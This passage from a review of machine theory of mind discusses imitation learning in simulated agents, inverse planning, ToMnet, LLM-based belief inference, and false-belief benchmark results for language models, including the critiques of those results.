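The recall test used episodes of ten consecutive trials, each 900 steps long, with the expert present only in the first. The full agent kept scoring well for several trials after the expert had left, although its training episodes had lasted only two trials. An agent trained without dropout could not continue alone even through the first trial. With six spheres and a route that crossed itself many times, the full agent could still follow perfectly, but it remembered the route less reliably than it did with five.

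The agent might also score highly in the expert's presence because seeing any other player prompts it to start moving. To rule this out, the team borrowed a test that psychologists had used on budgerigars, in which a task has two equally good solutions and each animal sees only one. In GoalCycle3D, the two solutions are the two directions around the spheres. Over 1,000 trials, every complete correct circuit the agent made went in the direction the expert had shown. This is strong evidence that the agent was imitating the expert, because both directions earned the same reward.

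The agent also copied bad demonstrations. When the expert bot took a wrong route, the agent followed it and kept repeating the route after the bot had gone, even though it lost a point for each wrong sphere. Erratic movement disrupted the agent much less, and it could still work out and remember the correct route when up to 30% of the expert's movement was random noise. Its training had included only near-perfect experts, so it had learned to tolerate unsteady movement but had no reason to learn that an expert might be wrong. Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with unreliable experts and experts with different goals, so that the agent learns whom to copy.

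They also probed the network and found a unit whose activity clearly showed whether the expert was present, and another that became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere. Neither unit records what the expert knows or wants. It is also unclear whether the agent remembers the route as a path across the ground or as an order of colours. Moving the spheres at the moment the expert leaves would distinguish the two, but the team did not try this.

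### Flexible knowledge without inference about minds

*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) tests how much flexibility a learner can gain from an expert without understanding what the expert is trying to do. A learner with that understanding can adapt, so a natural objection is that one who only copies movements should become rigid.

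Their simulated learners searched a 10-by-10 grid with walls and four possible reward sites, worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points. A learner lost a point for each move that earned nothing, and an episode ended at the first reward or after 40 moves. For ten episodes a learner could watch an expert that had already practised for 120, and for the next ten it was alone. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of each experiment and compared two simple ways of using what the expert did.

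In "decision biasing", the learner leans towards moves that take it closer to where it last saw the expert. Its policy is a mixture,

π = (1 − ω) π_own + ω π_social

where ω is the weight on the expert. If the learner would go up 25% of the time by its own lights, going up would bring it closest to the expert, and ω is 0.6, it now goes up with probability 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.7. In "value shaping", the learner adds a fixed bonus to the value of whichever action the expert took at a given spot, so it will tend to choose that action when it gets there itself. Neither rule has any place for the expert's goals or beliefs.

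Keßler and colleagues gave each rule to two kinds of learner. A model-free learner stores only how good each action has proved in each place. A model-based learner also builds a map of where each action leads. Between real actions, it simulates others on this map and updates the stored values of actions along the routes to a reward.

All the social learners outscored the solitary ones while the expert was present. After it left, the scores of model-free learners that had used decision biasing fell sharply, to below those of model-free learners that had never seen an expert. They had followed the expert along a narrow set of paths and learned little about anywhere else. Model-based learners that used decision biasing continued to improve and eventually scored highest of all. Value shaping still worked after the expert left, for both kinds of learner.

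More surprisingly, model-based learners that watched the expert formed internal maps closer to the expert's than solitary learners did, especially near the rewards. Following the expert took them to places where they could build a similar map, without being shown the expert's map or trying to infer it. When the researchers swapped two of the rewards, the model-based learners did worse at first and then recovered. When the researchers moved the starting points, model-based social learners kept their lead over solitary ones. A learner can therefore copy blindly and still gain knowledge it can use in new ways, provided it has a good way of learning from its own experience.

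This conclusion calls for caution because the simulations included no learner that inferred the expert's goals, so they cannot show how much such inference would have added. The walls also never moved during the test. The learners were given the expert's position or exact action, whereas the DeepMind agent had to work out from its laser readings what the other body was doing. That perceptual problem is harder, but it concerns bodies and places, and solving it does not require attributing a belief to anyone.

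### What imitation says about theory of mind

Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. Write *C* for successful copying and *T* for having a theory of mind. By Bayes' rule, seeing *C* multiplies the odds of *T* by

*p*(*C* | *T*) / *p*(*C* | not *T*)

Suppose 90% of agents with a theory of mind would learn to copy an expert, as would 80% of agents without one. The ratio of these two rates is 1.125, so someone who thought there was a 20% chance that an agent had a theory of mind should raise that estimate to about 22% after seeing it copy. These numbers are invented, but the simulations give good reason to think the true ratio is often close to one, because learners with no means of representing a mind copied well and benefited from it.

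The navigation tasks make it especially hard to tell whether an agent represents what the expert knows and wants. In GoalCycle3D, the expert always knows the right order and has the same goal as the agent, so the agent gains nothing by keeping the expert's knowledge and aims separate from the facts about the route. A more informative task could change the correct order while the expert is behind a wall. An agent that tracked what the expert had seen would then have a reason to stop copying it before losing any points, while an agent that merely stopped following experts after losing points would stop later.

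The DeepMind agent kept following a wrong demonstration, which is evidence against the idea that it evaluates what the expert knows. But its training never made that ability useful, so the result doesn't rule out that this kind of training could produce it. Bhoopchand and colleagues leave open whether a suitable range of training experience could lead to theory of mind. Other researchers build inferences about other agents' minds into the model. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a model for settings where agents have different goals. The model estimates another agent's goals and plans to decide whether watching that agent is more valuable than exploring directly.

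### Experts in an open world

The navigation worlds were designed so that agents would benefit from copying. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) used a setting with much more to do: Multi-Agent Craftax, a simplified game similar to Minecraft in which agents gather food, fight monsters and make tools. It has 22 achievements, such as placing a table or collecting coal, and many depend on earlier ones. The researchers trained experts, then trained a new agent among them for 100 million steps and used the transmission score to measure whether the experts had helped.

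They found no benefit. The expert averaged 15.84 achievements per episode. A new agent that could not see the experts averaged 15.44, one that could see them throughout averaged 14.44, and one that lost sight of them after 50 steps of each episode averaged 14.68. The transmission score is therefore

½ (14.44 − 15.44)/15.84 + ½ (14.68 − 15.44)/15.84 ≈ −0.056

with an uncertainty of 0.083 either way. Adding a prediction task modelled on Ndousse and colleagues' method gave −0.010, with an uncertainty of 0.080. Ye and colleagues conclude that existing social learning methods do not work in this environment and that better ones are needed.

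Their figures support a narrower conclusion, because the agent that never saw an expert was already within half an achievement of the expert's average. If seeing the experts had raised a new agent exactly to their level in both conditions, the transmission score would have been 0.40/15.84, or about 0.025, far smaller than the uncertainty. The experiment could have detected a large gain beyond the expert's level, or a large loss, but not successful imitation of this expert. A fairer test would use an expert much better than agents trained alone, as in both versions of Goal Cycle.

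The score also measures something different in Ye and colleagues' study. Bhoopchand and colleagues took one trained agent and varied whether it could see an expert. Ye and colleagues compared agents trained separately under different conditions, so their score measures whether experts speed up learning over a whole training run. It does not directly show whether a trained agent can learn a route or a recipe within one episode.

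Agents in the open world seldom stayed within sight of each other, and an agent can't copy what it does not see. This is a plausible obstacle to imitation, and the navigation tasks had largely removed it. When the researchers rewarded agents for staying close, the agents learned to follow one another but completed fewer achievements. Ye and colleagues suggest that staying near others takes time away from exploring and gathering, and that current methods learn too little from watching to make up for that. In Goal Cycle, by contrast, an agent could complete the whole task by following the expert's route.

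Agents in the open world did benefit from each other's presence in another way. When four agents learned together from scratch, they reached some of the harder achievements, such as collecting coal, more often than an agent learning alone. When they needed a crafting table, more than 90% of the time they used one that another agent had built, compared with the 75% expected if they chose at random among the four agents' tables. A table stays where it was built, so an agent can use it without having seen another agent build it.

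## Inferring goals and beliefs from what an agent does

An agent can follow an expert around a course, or use a neighbour's crafting table, without working out what anyone wants or knows. Researchers have tried two main ways of building machines that infer goals and beliefs from behaviour. One is to model how beliefs and desires produce actions, then reason backwards from an agent's actions to its beliefs and desires. The other is to train a network on the behaviour of many agents until it can predict how new agents will behave.

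### Planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed Bayesian inverse planning as a model of how people understand each other's actions. The observer assumes that the agent plans sensibly, then looks for the beliefs and desires that would have made its action likely. For an action *a*, a belief *b* and a desire *d*, Bayes' rule gives

*p*(*b*, *d* | *a*) ∝ *p*(*a* | *b*, *d*) × *p*(*b*, *d*)

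The last term is how plausible that belief and desire were before the agent moved. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer works out the right-hand side for every combination of belief and desire, then scales the results so that they add up to one. The term *p*(*a* | *b*, *d*) comes from a model of planning, usually a softmax rule:

*p*(*a* | *b*, *d*) = exp(β*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*a*′))

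Here *U*(*a*) is the net gain the agent expects from action *a*, and the sum is over all available actions. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when β is high, it almost never chooses badly.

Suppose Ann wants an apple, which is worth 3 to her. A far basket certainly has one, but the walk costs 1, so going there is worth 2. A box beside her costs nothing to reach. Opening it is worth 3 if she thinks it holds an apple and 0 if she thinks it is empty. With β = 1, the probability that she walks to the basket is

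- e² / (e² + e³) ≈ 0.27 if she thinks the box has an apple
- e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88 if she thinks it is empty

If the two beliefs seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing her walk to the basket makes it 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) ≈ 77% likely that she thinks the box is empty. An observer who assumed she chooses more carefully, with β = 2.5, would be 93% sure. Both probabilities concern only what Ann believes, and the box may well be full.

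Another possible explanation for her walk is that she prefers the basket's apples and values them at 5. If the observer gives this preference an even chance too, there are four combinations of belief and preference to consider. The same calculation then gives a 65% chance that she thinks the box is empty and a 60% chance that she has the preference. Each explanation makes the other less likely, so the observer has to infer beliefs and desires together.

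### The food-truck experiments

Early versions of the method assumed that the agent knew all the facts, which left no room for false beliefs. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, added perception. Let *s* be the situation, *o* what the agent sees in it, *b*₀ its belief before looking and *b*₁ its belief afterwards. Then

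*p*(*b*₀, *b*₁, *d*, *o*, *s* | *a*) ∝ *p*(*a* | *b*₁, *d*) × *p*(*b*₁ | *o*, *b*₀) × *p*(*o* | *s*) × *p*(*b*₀, *d*, *s*)

From right to left, the terms represent what was plausible at the start, what the agent would see from its position, how that would change its belief, and how likely it would then be to take the action.

Sixteen people watched animations in which a hungry student looks for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) share two parking spaces, so at least one truck is always missing. In one animation, the student passes the Korean truck, walks round a building, sees the Lebanese truck on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. Both the participants and the model inferred that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although it never appeared.

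Baker and colleagues compared the model with three simpler ones across 73 scenarios. The figures below are correlations with people's judgements, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Agent always knows the facts | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Cues from movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

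The last model links movement towards a truck directly to a judgement, without representing the agent's mind. It uses ten weights fitted to the participants' answers, and it matched their belief judgements about as well as the full model did. The belief judgements for these scenes therefore could not show that people were reasoning about a mind rather than following cues.

A second experiment separated the two explanations better. 176 people saw the agent's path but not the food carts, and inferred where the carts were. They knew that the agent preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A or B might be closed. In one scenario, the agent looks at the north spot, then the west one, and returns north without checking the east. People mostly concluded that B was in the north, C in the east and A in the west, where it must have been closed or the agent would have stopped. The full model's correlation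 with their judgements was 0.91, against 0.61 for the movement-cue model, even though the cue model now had 48 fitted weights.

All these figures measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy about the agent, which is an animated character with no beliefs. The method also needed a lot of preparation by hand, since Baker and colleagues listed every possible arrangement of trucks and a grid of possible desires in advance. Exact planning under partial observation is intractable in general, although approximate methods can handle some problems with millions of states.

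### A network that learns to model agents

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, replaced the handwritten model with a network, ToMnet, which learns how to size up an unfamiliar agent from a few episodes of its behaviour. It has three parts:

- The character net turns each of the agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The total summarises what this agent is generally like.
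- The mental state net takes that summary and the agent's moves so far in the current episode, and produces a second summary of its present state.
- The prediction net combines both summaries with the current layout. It predicts the agent's next move, which object the agent will end up taking, and where it will spend its time.

Training adjusts all three parts together to improve the predictions. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), two later systems, Trait-ToM and ToMnet-G, kept this three-part design.

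The agents lived in small grids with walls and coloured objects. In one experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave a fifth of them a high penalty for moving, so those agents usually took the closest object. When ToMnet was shown an agent making a long detour to an orange object, it predicted that the agent would go for orange again from anywhere in a new grid. When it was shown an agent taking the nearest object, it predicted the same choice again less confidently. This is much like the reasoning about Ann's walk, but nobody had given the network a formula for penalties and rewards.

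The agents in a harder population were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind but had a memory, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on another 120 that it had never observed. ToMnet inferred each agent's kind from its past behaviour. For example, it predicted that blind agents would keep going until they hit a wall and then turn.

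### The false-belief experiment

For a version of the Sally-Anne test, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that could see a five-by-five area around themselves and remember what they had seen. Each agent had to reach a star before taking its favourite object. When it stepped on the star, there was a 10% chance that the other objects would instantly change places. If this happened out of sight, the agent still acted on the old layout, so its next move was the same as if nothing had changed. ToMnet saw the whole grid, including the swap. It was trained on 40 such agents and tested on 40 new ones.

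The researchers then built scenes in which an agent passed its favourite object on the way to the star. If the object moved within the agent's view, the agent became much less likely to turn back towards the old location. If the object moved out of view, the agent was as likely to turn back as before. ToMnet predicted both patterns, but it did not learn a sharp limit to what agents could see and overestimated how much distant changes would affect them. The results were much the same when its training had included no swaps.

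ToMnet had therefore not learned the simplest wrong rule, that agents head for wherever their favourite object now is. But it may not have represented beliefs separately from behaviour. In training without swaps, an object was always still where the agent had last seen it. A network could learn that agents return to places where they passed a favourite object, and that they react to changes close by. Those two rules would produce roughly the right predictions and explain the blurred limit of vision. An imprecise estimate of what the agent can see would also explain the blurred limit, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

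At this stage ToMnet could predict only behaviour. To make it predict beliefs too, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the observed agents to report where they thought each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict those reports from the agents' movements. It learned to do this, even when the reports were false. This shows that a model can infer an agent's beliefs from its movements if it is trained with agents' beliefs as labels. Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that the approach will scale, because people have no direct access to what others believe. The reports also had no effect on what the agents did. ToMnet only watched, so the experiments did not test whether it could respond with a good action of its own.

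### Habits and strangers

An inverse planner can interpret a new agent's behaviour without training examples, as long as someone has supplied the possible beliefs and desires and a model of planning. ToMnet needed recorded behaviour from many agents, but it could learn about agents that no one knew how to describe. Its summaries of sighted agents without memory fell into two groups, and on inspection the researchers discovered that agents in one group followed walls clockwise and those in the other anticlockwise.

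They found the groups by penalising the network for putting too much information into its summaries, and had trouble seeing any structure without the penalty. An inverse planner is easier to inspect, because you can look up the probability it gave to each belief or remove one assumption and see what changes. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that a machine needs to explain why people act as well as predict what they will do, and that pattern recognition alone cannot provide the explanation.

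But an inverse planner can give a clear explanation that is wrong. Suppose Ann always walks to the basket out of habit. Her walk is then no evidence of what she thinks about the box, but the observer in the earlier example still assigns a 77% probability to her thinking it is empty. After five such walks, the probability rises to 99.7% if the observer assumes that her belief has stayed the same. An engineer could add habit as another possible explanation, but only after thinking of it. Baker and colleagues left five of their original 78 scenarios out of the analysis because the behaviour did not fit a rational agent. They also suggest that people may expect others to be rational even when those others are not. If so, an inverse planner could closely match human judgements, including the mistaken ones.

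ToMnet does not assume that agents are sensible. Trained on creatures of habit, it could learn to expect habits. It does depend on new agents resembling the ones it trained on, and Rabinowitz and colleagues measured this with agents that moved at random. Each agent had its own fixed probabilities for five possible moves, and a number α set how varied the moves were within a species. If an observer has seen an agent go left once, the ideal estimate of the probability that it will go left next time is

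(1 + α) / (1 + 5α)

The ideal estimate is 96% for the most predictable species (α = 0.01) and 25% for the most erratic (α = 3). ToMnet came close to the ideal estimates for the species it had trained on but made worse predictions about others. An observer that applied the 96% estimate to the erratic species would be badly overconfident. Training on a mixture of both species largely solved the problem because the network learned to predict both, but this only helps with kinds of agent included in the mixture.

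Cuzzolin regards it as an open question whether a theory of mind would help most in rare situations, where there is little behaviour to learn from, since a theory that a machine has learned from observation may have the same gaps as the observations.

### Language models as a source of hypotheses

Some recent systems try to avoid both the handmade list of hypotheses and the large training population. They use a language model to generate hypotheses about what a character might believe or want, and to estimate how likely the character's actions would be if each hypothesis were true. Another procedure then combines these estimates.

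Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automated most of inverse planning in this way. The language model first picks out the events and actions in a story and proposes the smallest set of mental states that might answer the question. It then suggests possible values for each one and estimates the probabilities in the formula, and AutoToM calculates the answer. If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM tries adding a mental state, such as a goal, or going back to an earlier event. It scores each version by

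*U* = −*H* − α*m*

where *H* is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty, *m* is the number of hidden mental states, and α is now the price of adding one. A 50–50 answer has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 answer has 0.33, so an addition that moves the answer from one to the other is worth making if α is below about 0.37.

In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses, and a monkey then damages them without her knowledge. AutoToM's first attempt uses only the state of the roses, what Kavya sees and what she believes, which leaves some doubt about whether she noticed the damage. Her starting to arrange the bouquet with those roses helps to resolve that doubt.

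The first version of AutoToM, using GPT-4o as its language model, averaged 80.9% on five sets of theory-of-mind questions, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. The largest gain, from 44.0% to 75.5%, was on MMToM-QA, which asks about the beliefs and goals of a person searching a home for an object. When the researchers chose the mental states by hand instead of automatically, the average was only 1.8 points higher, at 82.7%. However, the scoring rule rewards confidence rather than correctness, and a bad estimate from the language model can make a wrong answer look certain. Zhang and colleagues report that the language model sometimes suggests irrelevant hypotheses and misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are similar.

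*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) introduces Thought Tracing, a method that follows a character through a story without being given the question in advance. At each step, the model infers what the character perceived and updates four hypotheses about the character's thoughts, written in ordinary sentences. It then rates how likely each hypothesis makes the character's next action, on a six-option scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". When a few hypotheses have most of the weight, the method copies them and drops weaker ones. Finally, the model summarises the hypotheses for each step and adds the summaries to the story.

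Thought Tracing raised GPT-4o's score on a reworded set of Sally-Anne-style questions from 59.5% to 76.0%. GPT-4o scored 67.0% when asked to reason step by step without the method, and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 73.0% at its best setting. At that setting, o1 answered 97% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 49% of those where the character's belief was true. GPT-4o with Thought Tracing had a smaller gap, at 84.5% and 67.5%.

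It helped less on MMToM-QA, where GPT-4o's score rose from 56.5% to 60.0%, or to 69.0% when the model also reasoned step by step. The best o1 result was 76.5%. These scores are not comparable with AutoToM's, because Kim and colleagues used 200 text-only questions and replaced the names of rooms and objects with letters.

The weighting of hypotheses, the Bayesian part of Thought Tracing, contributed only a small part of the improvement. GPT-4o's score on the reworded questions fell by 4.2 points when Kim and colleagues gave all hypotheses equal weight, and by 16.2 points when they removed the step that infers what the character perceived. Much of the benefit seems to come from making the language model infer what the character could see, which it tends not to do unprompted.

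The method did not improve GPT-4o's answers about goals, which were right less than 40% of the time with or without it. When a character repeatedly came across the same object but kept searching elsewhere, the language models often guessed that the character wanted that object. In inverse planning, this behavior is evidence against that goal, because someone who wanted the object would probably have picked it up.

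## Written tests of belief reasoning in language models

Most evidence about theory of mind in language models comes from written tests. A researcher gives the model a story or a conversation, asks what one of the characters believes or will do next, and marks the answer. Such tests measure only literal theory of mind. The results from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, since newer models have replaced the ones tested.

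### Kosinski's bag of popcorn

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested several models on 40 false-belief tasks. Models published before 2020 solved almost none of them. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40%, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%. GPT-3.5 solved about 90%, roughly the level of a seven-year-old, according to Discover Magazine's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?*. Kosinski suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of learning language, because human writing is full of people who believe different things.

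A false-belief task has a loophole, however. A model can pass by assuming that the character is always wrong. Kosinski revised the tasks twice in 2023 after comments from reviewers, and the journal *PNAS* published the final study in 2024 as Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. In one of its stories, a bag is full of popcorn but the label says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without opening it. The model has to complete two sentences, one about what Sam sees when she finally opens the bag and one about what she tells a friend she has found. The right answers are "popcorn" and "chocolate". Three control versions make Sam's belief true:

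- Sam looks inside the bag before she reads the label.
- The label says "popcorn".
- A cousin phones Sam to tell her that the bag has popcorn in it, and she believes this.

Kosinski then repeated all four versions with popcorn and chocolate swapped, so a fixed preference for either word would not help a model pass. Each task required 16 answers, and he counted it as solved only if all 16 were right. A model that picked one of the two words at random would solve a task once in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 attempts on average.

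Under these rules GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, which matched the performance of six-year-olds in earlier studies. The stricter marking could account for much of the fall in GPT-3.5's score. If errors are independent, a model that gets 90% of single answers right will solve 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 19% of the tasks. By the same reasoning, GPT-4's 75% corresponds to getting about 98% of single answers right. The label still influenced some of GPT-4's answers. In the version where Sam had already looked inside the bag, 11.5% of its sampled answers had her telling her friend about chocolate.

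### Ullman's altered stories

Soon after Kosinski's first version appeared, Ullman (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that small changes could reverse the result. He altered two of the 40 tasks to make eight stories in which the character's belief should be true. GPT-3.5 failed them (*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2025). In one, the bag is transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe the label.

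Ullman argued that researchers should start out sceptical and give such failures more weight than a high average score, because many shortcuts, such as repeating the label, lead to the right answer in the original story. Only an altered story separates a model that uses a shortcut from one that infers what Sam knows. Kosinski's added controls partly answer this objection, since GPT-4 passed most of them. But these controls state that Sam looked inside or that someone told her, and none requires the model to infer that she can see through the bag.

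A model can also fail an altered story for reasons unrelated to belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many of these errors come from a limited model of the world, not from a failure to represent beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out where models went wrong. They found that models often failed to make the common-sense inference that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model with this gap might still reason well about belief if it were told what Sam has seen. Whatever the cause, anyone relying on the model's answer is misinformed about what she thinks.

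### Comparisons with people in 2024

In a larger comparison, Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave well-established psychological tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Meta's LLaMA2-70B and human participants, as PsyPost's *Stunning AI discovery GPT-4 often matches or surpasses humans* describes. Hu and colleagues note that GPT-4 did as well as people or better on indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection. It did worse at spotting a faux pas, for example when a guest calls the curtains ugly without knowing that the host has just bought them. GPT-4 identified the remark as hurtful but gave no definite answer on whether the guest knew. When the researchers asked whether the guest was more likely to have known or not, it usually answered correctly, so they attributed its earlier answers to caution rather than a failure of inference. LLaMA2 did better than people on the original faux pas questions,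 but apparently because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story implied.

Street and colleagues (2024) tested higher orders of belief with true-or-false statements about short stories. Some statements contained as many as six nested mental states. Others concerned plain facts in the same stories, to check whether wrong answers came from poor memory. According to de Haan and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM reached adult or near-adult performance. GPT-4 did better than adults at the sixth order. The comparison is slightly unfair to people, who have to hold a long nested sentence in mind, while a language model can process all its words together.

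Broader tests gave a less flattering picture. *ToMBench* (2024) covers eight kinds of task in English and Chinese. People averaged 86.1% and GPT-4 averaged 75.3%, although GPT-4 beat people on the false-belief questions. The most famous task was therefore a poor guide to the others. Some perfect scores from this period also need a second look. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B answered every question in the Strange Stories test correctly, but the same two models marked the answers. (Strange Stories are short scenes with lies, jokes, sarcasm and similar remarks, and the test-taker has to explain why a character said something untrue.)

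### Reasoning models and the flower on the suitcase

In January 2026, De Haan and colleagues tested four reasoning models (Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini), as well as Claude with its reasoning switched off. All five got full marks on first-order Sally-Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini lost marks on the second-order ones. All five also did nearly perfectly on Strange Stories. Two models lost marks on a story in which a father walks into a kitchen covered in spilt flour and says how clean everything is. Both considered that he might be sarcastic, but decided that he had not noticed the flour yet.

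The team also wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations. Each figure below averages a model's marks on two questions about one story. A full mark means a right answer with correct reasoning, and half a mark means the model came close or corrected itself when questioned.

| Change to the story | Claude | GPT-5 | R1 | Grok-3-mini | Claude, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through shoe box with a misleading label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
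| Road sign that the driver cannot read | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Friend has said what is really in the box | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Character filled and labelled the box himself | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Flower moved from a transparent bag to an aquarium | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flower moved from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friend phones to say he will move the flower | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

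In the suitcase story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves. While he is away, Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase and leaves too. Adu then returns, and the models are asked where he will look for the flower and where he thinks it is. De Haan and colleagues expect the answer "on the suitcase" to both questions, because the flower is in plain view when he walks in. In the Sally-Anne task, the marble is inside a box, so Sally can't see that it has moved. The models treated the two stories alike and predicted that Adu would look on the chest.

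De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. People do this so readily that they may not notice doing it, whereas a model has to work out from the words that an object on top of a suitcase is visible. A rival explanation is that the models recognise a famous test and give its usual answer. The summary of Claude's reasoning supports this. In it, Claude lists the events in order, calls the story a "classic false belief task" and concludes that Adu will look on the chest, without considering what he sees when he comes in. But de Haan and colleagues point out that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

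The rest of the table tests the two explanations better. The phone-call story has the same plot as the suitcase story, and the see-through box closely resembles the classic misleading container. If recognising the plot were enough to determine the answer, the models should have failed these stories too, but all four reasoning models got at least three-quarters of the marks. Both stories state the crucial fact. Lin tells Adu about the move, and the text about the box adds "so you can see what is inside". In the two stories that nearly every model failed, the reader has to infer what Adu can see.

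This pattern suggests that the models fail to make an inference, as Pi and colleagues found with transparent containers, though the inference need not involve a mental picture. Recognition may still contribute, because a familiar plot could lead a reasoning model to stop before it works out what is visible, even though it has plenty of room to do so. Two further stories would help to separate the explanations. The first would be the suitcase story with an added statement that Adu can see the suitcase from the door. If the models still answered "on the chest", the familiar plot would be overriding the text. The second would require the same inference in an unfamiliar plot, such as one in which a woman comes home and stands in front of a door that her son has repainted. If the models failed that too, recognition could not be the explanation.

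The item is also ambiguous. It says that Adu "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", and a reader could take the question to be about the moment before he has looked around. De Haan and colleagues did not test their stories on people, so nobody knows how many would answer "on the chest". A commenter on *A ToM test popcorn or chocolate*, a forum post about Ullman's transparent bag, admitted to answering "chocolate". This is weak evidence that people sometimes miss the alteration too. Each row of the table also rests on a single story, so the near-total failure was observed on only two stories.

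On the other five, Claude scored 100% with reasoning on and 70% with it off. Without reasoning, it said that a man who had just put toys in a shoe box and labelled it "nike shoes" would believe the label, but it reversed its answer when asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that training with verifiable rewards mainly makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, and does not give them a new kind of theory of mind. Claude's reversal fits this conclusion well, but comparing its scores with reasoning on and off is not a clean test of training, because Claude has gone through that training in both cases.

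### Conversations that people join and leave

A short story often states who saw what, which reveals part of the answer. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations instead. It has 256 of them, written by a language model and checked by people, and about 10,000 questions. In one conversation, Kailey leaves to get a coffee, and Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever before Kailey comes back. The model is given the whole conversation, including the part Kailey missed, and has to recognise that she does not know the breed.

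There are three main kinds of question:

- Belief: what breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? The model answers once in its own words and once by choosing between two options.
- Answerability: who could correctly say what breed the dog is? The model lists the people, then answers yes or no for each person.
- Access to information: given that Linda has a golden retriever, who knows this? The model again gives a list and then yes-or-no answers.

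The answers to all these questions depend on who was present when Linda mentioned the breed. A model that has inferred this should get them all right, while one that relies on surface cues may get only some right. Kim and colleagues therefore report a strict score that counts a set of questions only if the model answers all of them correctly, excluding the belief question it answers in its own words. They also made the wrong options share many words with the conversation, so that matching words would lead to wrong answers.

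GPT-4 scored 12.3% on this measure in 2023, and graduate students in computer science scored 87.5%. De Haan and colleagues reproduce figures from 2025 in which GPT-4o scored 11.1% and two reasoning models, R1 and OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 37.9% and 44.4%. However, o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model from OpenAI, scored below 2%. In 2026, one researcher reran part of FANToM on newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%.

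The improvement since 2023 is too large to be explained by sampling error, but the size of the remaining gap is much less certain. The rerun covered 174 of the 870 question sets and used a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, instead of the original rules to mark the answers. The human score comes from only 32 sets, of which the students must have got 28 entirely right, so the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%.

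People also had fewer chances to make a mistake than models did. Kim and colleagues did not ask the students the yes-or-no questions, which would have repeated the lists, so a student had to get three kinds of question right and a model had to get five. If a model got each kind right 92.4% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass all five in 0.924⁵ ≈ 67% of sets and pass three in 0.924³ ≈ 79%. That difference would account for more than half the gap. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model that leaves someone off the list is also likely to answer "no" when asked about that person.

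Some answer keys are doubtful too. In one conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition to a group that includes Elena, who then leaves. Nina arrives, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model answered that he thinks she knows about it, which is reasonable if he has mistaken her for Elena.

Other errors were plainly the models' own. Claude Opus 4.8 treated a man who joined a conversation late as though he had heard an earlier story about volunteering in Ecuador. GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake, leaving people off its lists of who knew a fact unless the conversation explicitly confirmed that they knew it. The newer models were better at choosing between two stated beliefs than at listing who knew a fact. The students did about equally well on both, as expected if they answered from a single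 understanding of the conversation.

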